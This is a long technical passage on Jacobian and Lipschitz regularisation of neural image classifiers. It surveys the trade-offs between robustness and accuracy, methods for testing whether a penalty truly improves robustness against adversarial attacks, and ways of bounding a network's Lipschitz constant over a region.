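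Yang and colleagues contrast their result with an example by Tsipras and co-authors in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. One input feature equals the label, apart from occasional errors, and each of the others is noise with an average of r for one class and −r for the other. The most accurate classifiers combine all the features, but an attacker can shift each noisy feature by 2r to give it the other class's distribution. Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this example because the classes overlap.

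### What learning a smooth classifier takes

Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods they tried had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout to two of these methods narrowed the gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. They conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off, not the data. Prach and Lampert similarly argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. If that trend held, a gain of 30 points would take 64 times as much data.

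The number of parameters also limits how small L can be. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have an L of at least roughly √(nd/p). For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, this formula gives a minimum L of about 28 with 60,000 parameters and about 1 with 47 million. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so these figures illustrate the scaling and are not targets for a real network.

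The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than it could without fitting the noise.
- The inputs are spread out so that any smooth function is close to its average at almost all of them.
- The parameters are bounded, and small changes to them change the model's output only slightly.

A model that does not fit the wrong labels in its training data does not meet the first condition and may need fewer parameters. The theorem does not contradict Yang and colleagues, who assume clean labels and place no limit on model size.

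### When a model ignores changes that matter

A very strict limit can make a model insensitive to changes that should affect its output. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) describes how Jacobsen, Tramèr and co-authors exposed this failure by changing the essential content of images without changing the network's output. This worked even on networks certified against perturbations up to a stated size. Such attacks are harder to automate than ordinary ones because a person has to judge whether the content has changed.

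If a perturbation smaller than the certified radius turns one digit into another, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer, because the network must still give the old one. This can happen even when the radius is smaller than the distances between images of different classes in the dataset. Erasing nine fully bright pixels moves an MNIST image by a Euclidean distance of 3, less than the 4.06 that separates most images from their nearest neighbour of another class. Yet erasing nine pixels may be enough to open the loop of a 9 so that people read it as a 4. The radius in a requirement should therefore be smaller than any change that people would consider meaningful, even if the distances in the dataset seem to allow a larger one.

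Avrutskiy addresses this by training the model's derivatives to match the correct ones, instead of making them all small. He tests the method on a task where the correct derivatives can be computed. The network takes a 41-by-41-pixel image of a cube and outputs the positions of the cube's corners. The cube can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so its possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 1,681-dimensional space. For an image that is not on this surface, he defines the correct output as the corner positions of the cube whose image is closest.

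With ordinary training, the largest network had a test error of 0.45% of the outputs' standard deviation, but the gradient of one output had a length of 2.70. To first order, a perturbation of length 0.1 could shift that output by 0.27, almost its standard deviation of 0.3. Training on the image derivatives made the network 25 times as accurate on clean images. Avrutskiy also reports that a robust version of the method removed the trade-off between the two kinds of failure, leaving only the network's capacity as a limit.

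The derivatives are easy to obtain here because the software that draws the cube also supplies them. For photographs of cats and dogs, nobody has a formula for how the correct answer changes with the pixels. Avrutskiy acknowledges that even first derivatives are hard to obtain for real-world problems.

### Why a requirement may need to name directions

A smaller version of the cube task shows what the correct derivatives look like. Suppose an object at position s produces an image with two pixels, (s, 2s), and the model has to return s. A model with the Jacobian (1, 0) and one with the Jacobian (0.2, 0.4) are both exact on clean images. No movement of the object could change the image along (2, −1), but a perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction changes the first model's output by 0.089 and leaves the second model's output unchanged.

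The second model's singular value is 0.447, the lowest an accurate model can have, because the image moves by √5 whenever s changes by 1. Halving its Jacobian to (0.1, 0.2) would meet a stricter limit, but the model's output would then change by only half as much as s. An upper limit alone cannot distinguish this failure from an improvement. A better requirement would set a lower limit on the response along (1, 2) and an upper limit along (2, −1). Checking each limit takes one Jacobian-vector product.

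Contractive autoencoders find such directions from the data. Besides the Jacobian penalty, their training loss measures how well they reconstruct an input from its compressed description. The penalty tries to reduce sensitivity in every direction, while the reconstruction loss resists wherever the data vary. In the simplest linear case, with the penalty on the whole reconstruction, each direction has its own gain g (the factor by which the model multiplies a change). If the data have variance v in that direction, training minimises

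(1 − g)²v + λg²

which gives g = v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps a gain of 0.91, while one with variance 0.01 keeps a gain of only 0.09. The singular values thus stay large along the data and become small away from them, although nobody named the directions. If the penalty applies only to the encoder, the encoder could shrink its output tenfold and the decoder could enlarge it again. Making the two share their weights prevents this.

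### Larger singular values in better image generators

Image generators that work by removing noise provide a recent test of this idea. Their central component, the denoiser, receives a noisy image and predicts the clean one. For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If those images differ widely, a small change in the input should change the prediction a lot.

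Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three denoisers trained on ImageNet: a small one, a large one, and the large one with an improved training method. They estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of each Jacobian at 19 noise levels, using 100 images per level. These equal the singular values for an ideal denoiser, and the team treats the two as interchangeable. Models that generated better images had larger values, especially in the early and middle steps of generation. The models' denoising errors did not reflect the difference.

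Comparing three models cannot show whether larger singular values cause better images, so the experiments also changed these values during training, in two ways. The first method adds random noise to the denoiser's input, which has the effect of penalizing the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. The second shifts the input slightly in the direction that would correct the denoiser's error and trains the denoiser to return the clean image. If the shift is a fifth of the error, the denoiser has to amplify the shift about fivefold. For an ideal denoiser, the error points mostly along the directions with large eigenvalues, so the second method increases amplification most in those directions.

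The table shows the results for the small model. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Change to training | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 59.8 |
| Random noise, weight 0.1 | 56.1 |
| Random noise, weight 1 | 63.2 |
| Amplification, target gain 5 | 54.4 |
| Amplification, target gain 10 | 56.8 |
| Random noise (0.1) and amplification (5) | 52.4 |

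The mild penalty improved the images without changing the ten largest eigenvalues, which suggests that it suppressed only unhelpful directions. With guidance, a common technique for improving image quality, the strong penalty also reduced the largest eigenvalues, and its FID was worse than with no penalty. Amplification also improved the FID of a larger model from 41.1 to 36.8 and that of a model with a different architecture from 60.8 to 55.1. Amplifying every direction at once failed in a two-dimensional test, producing an overly sensitive model that did not learn the data.

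The gains were smaller under more realistic conditions. With strong guidance and only 20 steps, the combined method lowered FID from 13.0 to 12.3. Graikos and colleagues measured image quality, not resistance to attacks, so the larger singular values may have made the denoisers easier to manipulate. Still, a cap on the largest singular value would favour the worst of their three original models.

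### Compression can raise the largest singular value

Engineers often compress a network to save memory and time, either by deleting whole neurons or by replacing each weight matrix with one that has few non-zero singular values. Both methods work best when a few neurons or singular values already dominate. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) argues that this concentration creates a few very sensitive directions. The first two rows of the table show the earlier pair of matrices with equal Frobenius norms, and the third adds a matrix with only one non-zero singular value.

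| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 and 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.16 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The last matrix is the easiest to compress and has the largest worst-case sensitivity. A nuclear norm penalty favors matrices that are easy to compress, so it raises the largest singular value if the Frobenius norm stays fixed. If the Frobenius norm can change, the penalty also shrinks the weights, which tends to lower the largest singular value. Barsbey and colleagues studied a similar penalty that encourages a network to rely on fewer neurons, and found that the effect of concentration eventually outweighed the effect of smaller weights, reducing robustness.

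One test of the mechanism used a small network on MNIST, with a nuclear-norm penalty and a fixed Frobenius norm. As the penalty increased, the network became easier to compress, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular vectors and moved the network's internal representation further. Robustness also fell in larger convolutional networks and in transformers.

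Adversarial training made all the networks more robust but did not remove the difference between them. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Enlarging the weights made ordinary attacks more effective but did not make networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

A compressible network still has an advantage if the engineer needs to compress it. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network trained to be compressible never matched the uncompressed ordinary network in clean or robust accuracy. But when they deleted many neurons from both, the ordinary network lost far more accuracy. They suggest combining moderate pruning with other methods, such as storing each weight with fewer bits. They also got better results by limiting how much the strongest neurons differed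 from one another. Since compression changes the singular values, the engineer should measure them again on the compressed model.

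## Testing whether a smaller value made the model more robust

Training with a Jacobian penalty directly minimises the Jacobian's norm, so a smaller norm after training shows only that the optimisation worked. Showing that the model is also harder to fool requires separate evidence. Across large collections of networks, the norm correlates more strongly with errors on ordinary test data and under tiny perturbations than with errors under strong attacks.

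### Sensitivity and test error in thousands of networks

Novak and colleagues asked whether, among networks that fit their training images equally well, the less sensitive ones make fewer mistakes on new images. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the width (up to 65,536 units), the depth (up to 65 layers), the activation function, the optimiser and the learning rate. They kept only the networks that had learned the training set almost perfectly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over the test images.

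Networks with smaller norms tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, and the same was true on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In pairs of networks that differed in a single setting, four changes reduced both the norm and the gap: training on correct labels instead of random ones, adding shifted and flipped copies of the images, using ReLUs instead of an activation function that levels off, and updating on small batches instead of the whole training set.

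The study concerns ordinary test images, and Novak and colleagues point out that attacks use a much more specific kind of perturbation. They used the Jacobian of the probabilities because the logits' Jacobian predicted test performance less well. That suggests part of the correlation comes from confidence. Confidence shrinks the derivatives of probabilities, as in the earlier logistic regression.

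The derivatives shrink when the model is confident, whether or not its answer is correct. A confident mistake can therefore look as stable as a confident correct answer. In the experiments, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, although the images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified.

To compare points near the training data with points far from it, the team trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm around an ellipse through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose between digits, more so when they belonged to different classes. It stayed level around random ellipses, which pass nowhere near a real image. A decision boundary has to lie somewhere between two classes, so a test that measures the norm only at the digits samples the places where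 it is lowest.

### Rankings under attack

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, compared networks' average Frobenius norm with their accuracy under attack. They used all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small image classifiers, each trained in the same ordinary way. They attacked every network with perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount, from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They then ranked the networks by each measure and checked how often pairs of networks were in the same order in both rankings.

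The rankings agreed well for FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, and for small perturbations in the other attacks. At larger perturbations they no longer agreed well, especially for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern for a measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

The obvious explanation is that the linear approximation fails at larger distances, but the attacks may also have left too little accuracy to rank the networks reliably. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Architectures found by searching for clean accuracy kept less than 19% accuracy under APGD at a perturbation size of only 1/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers and reports that AutoAttack, which includes APGD, reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. When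 almost every network fails on almost every image, the order of the networks is close to noise. An engineer can avoid this second problem by testing at several perturbation sizes, including some at which the undefended model still classifies many images correctly.

### Jacobian norms beside attack distances

Another test compares the measure with the distance at which an attack succeeds. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports both for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian norm it reports is the length of the matrix's longest row, which limits how fast any single output can change, and the value given is the largest over the test images. The attack distance is a median, the Euclidean length of the perturbation at which PGD fools the network on half the images. The paper's training penalty acts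 on the largest loss gradient in each batch.

| Network and training | Largest norm | Median distance | Error at distance 0.1 | Error at distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 11.67 | 0.09 | 56.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-34, penalty | 3.12 | 0.17 | 27.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial training | 2.91 | 0.25 | 18.2% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34, penalty and tanh layer | 0.99 | 0.21 | 28.7% | 94.5% |
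| AllCNN, ordinary | 2.12 | 0.13 | 38.1% | 94.1% |

The penalty cut the norm to about a quarter and nearly doubled the median distance, so the smaller norm came with greater robustness. The improvement was limited, because at a distance of 1.5 the attack still fooled the penalised network on every image.

The norm poorly predicts which of two different models is more robust. The ordinary AllCNN, a nine-layer convolutional network, has a smaller norm than the adversarially trained ResNet-34, but PGD attacks succeed against it with perturbations about half as large. The network with the smallest norm of the five isn't the most robust either. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing a maximum over images with a median, and part from differences in margins, which the table doesn't include.

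### A flat spot next to a cliff

The slope at a single point can be a very misleading measure of robustness. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier chooses the class by the sign of f(x) = tanh(100(x − 0.1)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. At x = 0 the output is almost exactly −1, and the slope, which is the only singular value, is about 0.0000008. At x = 0.2 the output is almost exactly +1, so the class has changed.

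| Perturbation from x = 0 | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000000008 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | 0.00009 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000008 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000002 | 2 |

The second derivative at x = 0 gives no warning, since it is only about 0.00016.

Without the tanh, f would be the linear model 100(x − 0.1), with an output of −10 and a slope of 100 at x = 0. Dividing the size of the output by the slope gives the correct distance to the decision boundary, 0.1. Adding the tanh makes the slope at x = 0 about 120 million times smaller but doesn't move the boundary. The same calculation then gives a supposedly safe distance of more than a million.

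This is worse than the rescaling of logits discussed earlier, which changes the slope and the margin by the same factor. Here the slope vanishes at x = 0 while the margin stays large, so even their ratio looks excellent at that point. We can detect the fault only by limiting the slope over the whole region. The steepest slope of f is 100, which gives a safe distance of 0.01. This distance is valid, though ten times smaller than necessary.

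### Why the value at an image can be too low

In the example, the output has to rise by 2 between x = 0 and x = 0.2, so its average slope is 10. If the function is flat at both ends, it must be steeper than 10 somewhere in between. Similarly, when any network that separates two images of different classes is made flatter at those images, more of the change in its output has to happen between them.

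A penalty computed only at training inputs can encourage this. The line 10(x − 0.1) has the same outputs as f at 0 and 0.2 (to within rounding) and the same boundary. At those two inputs the squared slope is 100 for the line and almost 0 for f, so a penalty on it favours f, although f is ten times steeper at the boundary. In practice the architecture and the classification loss limit how sharply a network can bend, so the effect is usually much milder. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* reports the average Frobenius norm on MNIST images and on copies perturbed by DeepFool. With the Jacobian penalty, the norm rose from 0.0315 on the original images to 0.055 on the perturbed ones. With adversarial training, which uses perturbed images, it hardly changed (0.141 and 0.143). The penalised network still had the lower norm on both sets of images, but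 its value at the original images understated its sensitivity nearby by more than 40%.

A network can have low curvature without being robust, because a steep linear function has no curvature. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network, and compared networks adversarially trained for pixel changes of 0.1 and of 0.2. Their robust accuracies differed substantially, but their losses rose along similar paths and their gradients turned by similar amounts between steps. The number of steps before the prediction changed distinguished the networks better. The experiment covers one small architecture, but it supports recording when predictions fail as well as how smoothly the loss rises.

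The softmax also saturates, flattening as tanh does in the example. This affects the measure that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026). They use the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predicted probabilities diverge from their original values as the input changes. They report that this measure correlates strongly with vulnerability to attacks on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images, and they interpret low values at confident predictions as a sign of stability.

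For two classes, the measure equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the gap between the logits. A developer could therefore lower it by scaling up the logits, as with the probabilities discussed earlier. If the gap is 2, multiplying the logits by 5 cuts the measure to about 1/90 of its original value. The measure may still rank networks trained in the usual way well.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the measure is at most the squared spectral norm of the logits' Jacobian times the largest value of p(1 − p) over the classes. This bound is missing a factor of 2. For example, with one input x and logits x and −x, the measure at x = 0 is 1, but the formula gives 0.5.

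### When the norm does not match the threat

The two matrices compared at the start had the same singular values but responded differently when every input could change. With 784 pixels, the difference can be much larger. Suppose one single-output model has a slope of 1 for one pixel and 0 for the rest, and another has a slope of 1/28 for every pixel. Both gradients have a Euclidean length of 1, so both models have a singular value of 1. If an attacker may change every pixel by 0.1, the first output moves by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 2.8. Finlay and colleagues explain that the relevant quantity for such an attack is the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum is 1 for the first model and 28 for the second.

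The spectral norm can also measure the wrong change in the output. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) studies networks that replace physics solvers, where the attacker wants to increase the squared prediction error. The spectral norm measures how far a small perturbation of a given length can move the output, but the largest movement may hardly affect the error. Suppose the Jacobian is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the prediction is already off by (1, −1), so the squared error is 2. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the top singular direction, (1, 1), raises the squared error to 2.09. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) raises it to 2.29, although the output moves only a third as far. In the paper's experiments, the damage from actual attacks followed a measure based on the error more closely than the spectral norm,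 especially for small perturbations.

One can also measure how far the outputs spread when the input varies over a whole neighbourhood, instead of measuring a slope. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) measures sensitivity by the volume of a box enclosing all the outputs that perturbations of a given size could produce. For the tanh example with perturbations of up to 0.2, the box is an interval of length 2, so the measure detects the jump. With several outputs, the volume can be misleading because it multiplies their ranges. Two outputs with ranges of 10 and 0.001 give a volume of 0.01, while ranges of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.04, so the first model is rated less sensitive even though its outputs can change far more.

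### Larger decision regions can mislead

Hoffman and colleagues supported their penalty partly with pictures showing that the predicted class stayed the same over a larger region around an image. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, tested whether larger regions mean better protection. They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with a spectral penalty, a Frobenius penalty, a penalty on the layers' norms, weight decay or no regularisation. For every validation image, they sampled points on spheres of different sizes and searched for the smallest sphere with a point that the network assigned to another class.

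On Fashion-MNIST, the spectral and Frobenius penalties gave larger regions on average than the other methods. On KMNIST, all the regularisation methods gave regions of similar size but differed in how well they resisted attacks. Weight decay gave large regions there but poor protection, so choosing a model by the size of its regions could have meant picking one of the weaker ones. This is what Johansson and colleagues mean when they call the reasoning about Jacobian penalties misleading, though they do not claim that the penalties are useless. The spectral penalty gave the best protection against PGD on KMNIST, and each of the three norm penalties was best for some combination of dataset and attack.

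Random sampling probably explains part of the discrepancy, since random directions rarely come close to the worst one. If a flat boundary is at distance 1 and we try 1,000 random directions in 784 dimensions, we can expect the nearest crossing we find to be at a distance of about 9. The ratio of sampled to true distance is different for a curved boundary, so sampled distances can rank two models in the wrong order. Johansson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a smooth loss with large gradients helps an attacker find a misclassified input. Two models with equally large regions can therefore differ in how easily a gradient attack finds a point outside them.

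### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

A model can also resist a gradient attack because its gradient is useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on this effect, and attacks designed to get around it broke through. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds of useless gradient: missing or wrong, random, and vanishing or exploding.

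Vanishing gradients are the problem to check for after Jacobian regularisation. In the tanh example, the output at x = 0 rounds to exactly −1 in 32-bit precision. If the software computes the slope of tanh from the output as 1 − tanh², as is common, the slope is exactly zero. A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 then never moves, so the model appears robust. Random sampling within 0.2 of x = 0, however, finds the other class a quarter of the time.

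The last layer of a classifier can have the same effect. The tanh layer in Finlay and colleagues' experiments squashes the logits before the softmax. In ResNeXt-34, a related network trained with both a penalty and adversarial training, adding this layer barely changed the error at a distance of 0.1 (from 12.5% to 12.1%) but raised the median distance from 0.31 to 0.56. The network may have become more robust on images it already classified confidently, or PGD may have got stuck on them. Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, and found it weaker than PGD on every model. This is some evidence that PGD didn't get stuck, but it isn't conclusive, because an attack that is weaker on average may still succeed on the images where PGD fails.

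Even without vanishing gradients, using a weak attack to compare models can lead to choosing the wrong one. Jung and colleagues searched their architectures for the highest accuracy under FGSM with pixel changes of 1/255. The table compares the result of one search method with the result of a search for clean accuracy and with the best value any architecture reached in each column.

| Architecture chosen for | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
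|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% |
| Best in each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% |

The search came close to the best possible result under FGSM but reached less than half of the best result under APGD. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that reduce the margin, so it needs no gradients. It was far weaker than APGD on these ordinary networks, as expected when gradients are informative. If Square does better than a gradient attack, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

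AutoAttack combines Square with three gradient attacks for this reason. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings, so the check is needed even for models trained with a respected method.

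### A test procedure

The engineer should train a second model with the same architecture but no penalty, and run every test on both. The tests should use held-out images that both models classify correctly, and the engineer should also report each model's clean accuracy.

1. **Check the margins.** Divide each image's largest singular value by its margin. If the values and the margins have shrunk by the same factor, the penalty has only rescaled the logits.
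2. **Measure at more points.** Compute the singular values at training images, at held-out images, and at held-out images with added noise and with adversarial perturbations. Low values only at training images mean that the effect does not carry over to new data. A sharp rise at the perturbed copies is a sign of curvature.
3. **Compare predicted and actual changes.** Move each image by a distance r along its top singular vector v, and divide the change in the logits by rσ₁. Repeat for larger r and for −v, since a curved function can be flat on one side and steep on the other. A ratio near 1 means that the linear prediction holds. In the tanh example, the ratio is about 2,200 at r = 0.05 and 12 million at r = 0.1.
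4. **Increase the attack size.** Run a gradient attack with many steps and several random starts, at sizes from well below the required radius up to no limit at all. Accuracy should fall steadily to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing.
5. **Change the attack's loss.** Attack the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and try dividing all the logits by 10 or 100 first. Division leaves every prediction unchanged, so if it makes the attack succeed more often, saturation was hiding the gradients.
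6. **Attack without gradients.** Run Square and an attack that sees only the predicted class, and also try adversarial images made for the unpenalised model. Successes on images that survived the gradient attack show that the gradients were misleading.
7. **Match the threat.** Repeat the attacks with the kind of perturbation that the requirement names. If the model has improved against perturbations of limited Euclidean length but not against small changes to every pixel, the penalty used the wrong norm.

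For step 4, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 as well as 8/255, which shows how quickly each model degrades. The unlimited attack is useful because the correct result is known in advance. An attacker who can change every pixel by the full range can replace the image with any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every image the same class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on the machine reading of ballots, one ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy under such an attack. That attack used the cross-entropy loss, as did the other iterative attacks that worked poorly on this architecture.

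Step 6 needs an attack that uses only the predicted class. Square relies on the scores, and saturated scores can be as flat as the gradients. The Boundary attack starts from an input in another class and moves towards the original while the class stays wrong. In the tanh example, it could start at x = 0.2 and would stop just above 0.1, at the true boundary. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that the result can also be mixed. If a defended model does well against gradient attacks and only fairly well against attacks without gradients, it has probably gained some real robustness and hidden some of its gradients.

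An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the engineer has to combine the results image by image rather than average the accuracies across attacks. The resulting accuracy is still only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed, and only a proof can rule that out. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of five widely used warning signs of hidden gradients as proof that a defence was sound, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

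As with randomised smoothing, the precision of the measured accuracy depends on the number of images. With 1,000 images, the standard error can be as high as 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much of a difference comes from the penalty and how much from random variation between runs.

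## Proving that a limit holds over a whole region

Measurements at sampled inputs give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. One singular value above the limit proves that a model fails, but proving that it passes requires an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian that holds everywhere in the region.

### A steep piece with no test point

Consider a network with one input and three ReLUs:

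f(x) = ReLU(x) + 9 ReLU(x − 0.42) − 9 ReLU(x − 0.48)

For example, a function might have slope 1 everywhere between 0 and 1 except from 0.42 to 0.48, where its slope is 10. A tester who measures the slope at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 finds 1 every time. Comparing the outputs at neighbouring test points gives a closer estimate. The output rises from 0.4 at x = 0.4 to 1.04 at x = 0.5, so the maximum slope L must be at least 6.4, still below the true value of 10.

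Suppose the predicted class changes when f reaches 0.7. At x = 0.4, the output is 0.3 below this threshold, and a move of only 0.048 changes the class. Using a slope of 1 gives a distance of 0.3, which is too large to be safe, while dividing 0.3 by the true L gives a safe distance of 0.03.

A method called CLEVER estimates L by sampling gradient norms around an input, fitting a distribution with a finite upper end to the largest ones, and taking that upper end as the estimate. This allows for steep points that the samples miss, but the estimate may be too high or too low, so it doesn't prove that a limit holds over the whole region.

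### Bounding the Jacobian with intervals

Interval arithmetic gives a true upper bound by replacing each uncertain number with a range. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose output is the gap between two logits:

g = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

At the input (0.5, 0) the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If an attacker may change each input by up to 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

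1. Bound the input to each ReLU. The first ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the second from −0.1 to 1.1.
2. Bound each ReLU's slope. The first unit is always on, so its slope is 1. The second may be on or off, so its slope lies in [0, 1].
3. Combine the slopes with the weights. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 − [0, 1] = [1, 2], and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 − 2 × [0, 1] = [−1, 1].
4. Take the largest absolute values, 2 and 1. The spectral norm is at most √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, everywhere in the region.

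The product of the layers' norms gives a looser bound of 3√2, or about 4.24. The range [0, 1] also contains every slope that the generalised Jacobian allows at a kink, so kinks need no separate treatment. For the earlier example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere, the calculation gives a valid bound of 2.

The table shows how the bound changes with the size of the region.

| Change allowed in each input | Units that may switch | Interval bound | Exact L |
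|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | one | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | both | 2.83 | 2.24 |

In the largest region, the bound combines a derivative of 2 with a derivative of −2, but no setting of the two units produces both at once. We can remove this error by treating "first unit on" and "first unit off" as separate cases. Each case has a bound of 2.24, which is exact. Verifiers use this technique, which is called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided units may lead to more than a million cases.

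### Following the inputs through the network

A bound on the Jacobian may fail to prove that a safe decision is safe. With changes of up to 0.2, the interval bounds allow the gap to fall by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than its starting value of 0.5. But the smallest gap anywhere in the region is 0.1, so the class never changes.

A verifier can prove this by bounding the undecided ReLU with a straight line. For z between −0.1 and 1.1, ReLU(z) is at most 0.917z + 0.092. Substituting x₁ + 2x₂ for z gives

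g ≥ 1.083x₁ − 0.833x₂ − 0.092

which is at least 0.067 throughout the region. The line works better because the bound remains a function of x₁ and x₂, so opposing effects of the same input can cancel. Interval arithmetic loses this connection. For x between 0 and 1, it puts x − x anywhere between −1 and 1.

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), Shi and co-authors propagate bounds through the calculation of the Jacobian and refine them with branch and bound. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, say that the results are nearly as tight as those of mixed-integer programming, which is exact, and that the approach works on larger models.

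### Computing L exactly

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes L exactly by searching a ReLU network's linear pieces for the largest Jacobian norm. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. One set of constraints reproduces the forward pass, which rules out on-off patterns that no input in the region can produce. Another reproduces the backward pass for the same pattern, and the solver maximises the norm of the resulting gradient.

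LipMIP handles attackers who can change every input by up to a fixed amount, and attackers whose absolute changes can add up to no more than a fixed total. It does not cover Euclidean distances, because its constraints have to be linear. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but a user who stops it early still gets a valid upper bound.

This slowness is probably unavoidable. Virmaux and Scaman had already shown that computing L exactly for Euclidean distances is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for their two distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The result concerns worst-case networks, so trained ones may be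 easier.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that, for the same two distances and piecewise-linear networks, a short, easily checked certificate can prove that a network violates Lipschitz robustness at a given point. The certificate lists the linear piece that each unit is on and the output condition that fails, and linear programming then confirms that some input matches both. Nobody has found equally short proofs for all networks that meet the limit. Wurm's argument doesn't extend to Euclidean distances, because they make the constraints non-linear.

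### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, by Fazlyab and co-authors, bounds L for Euclidean distances without checking each on-off pattern separately. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input, and by no more than the input does.

The earlier example of |x|, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how this improves on the layer-product bound of 2. If x changes by d, let u and v be the changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. Then u(d − u) ≥ 0 and v(−d − v) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives u² + v² ≤ d(u − v), and therefore

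(u + v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u − v)² ≤ 2d(u − v) − (u − v)² ≤ d²

The network's output changes by u + v, which is never more than d. This proves that L is at most 1, and the bound is exact.

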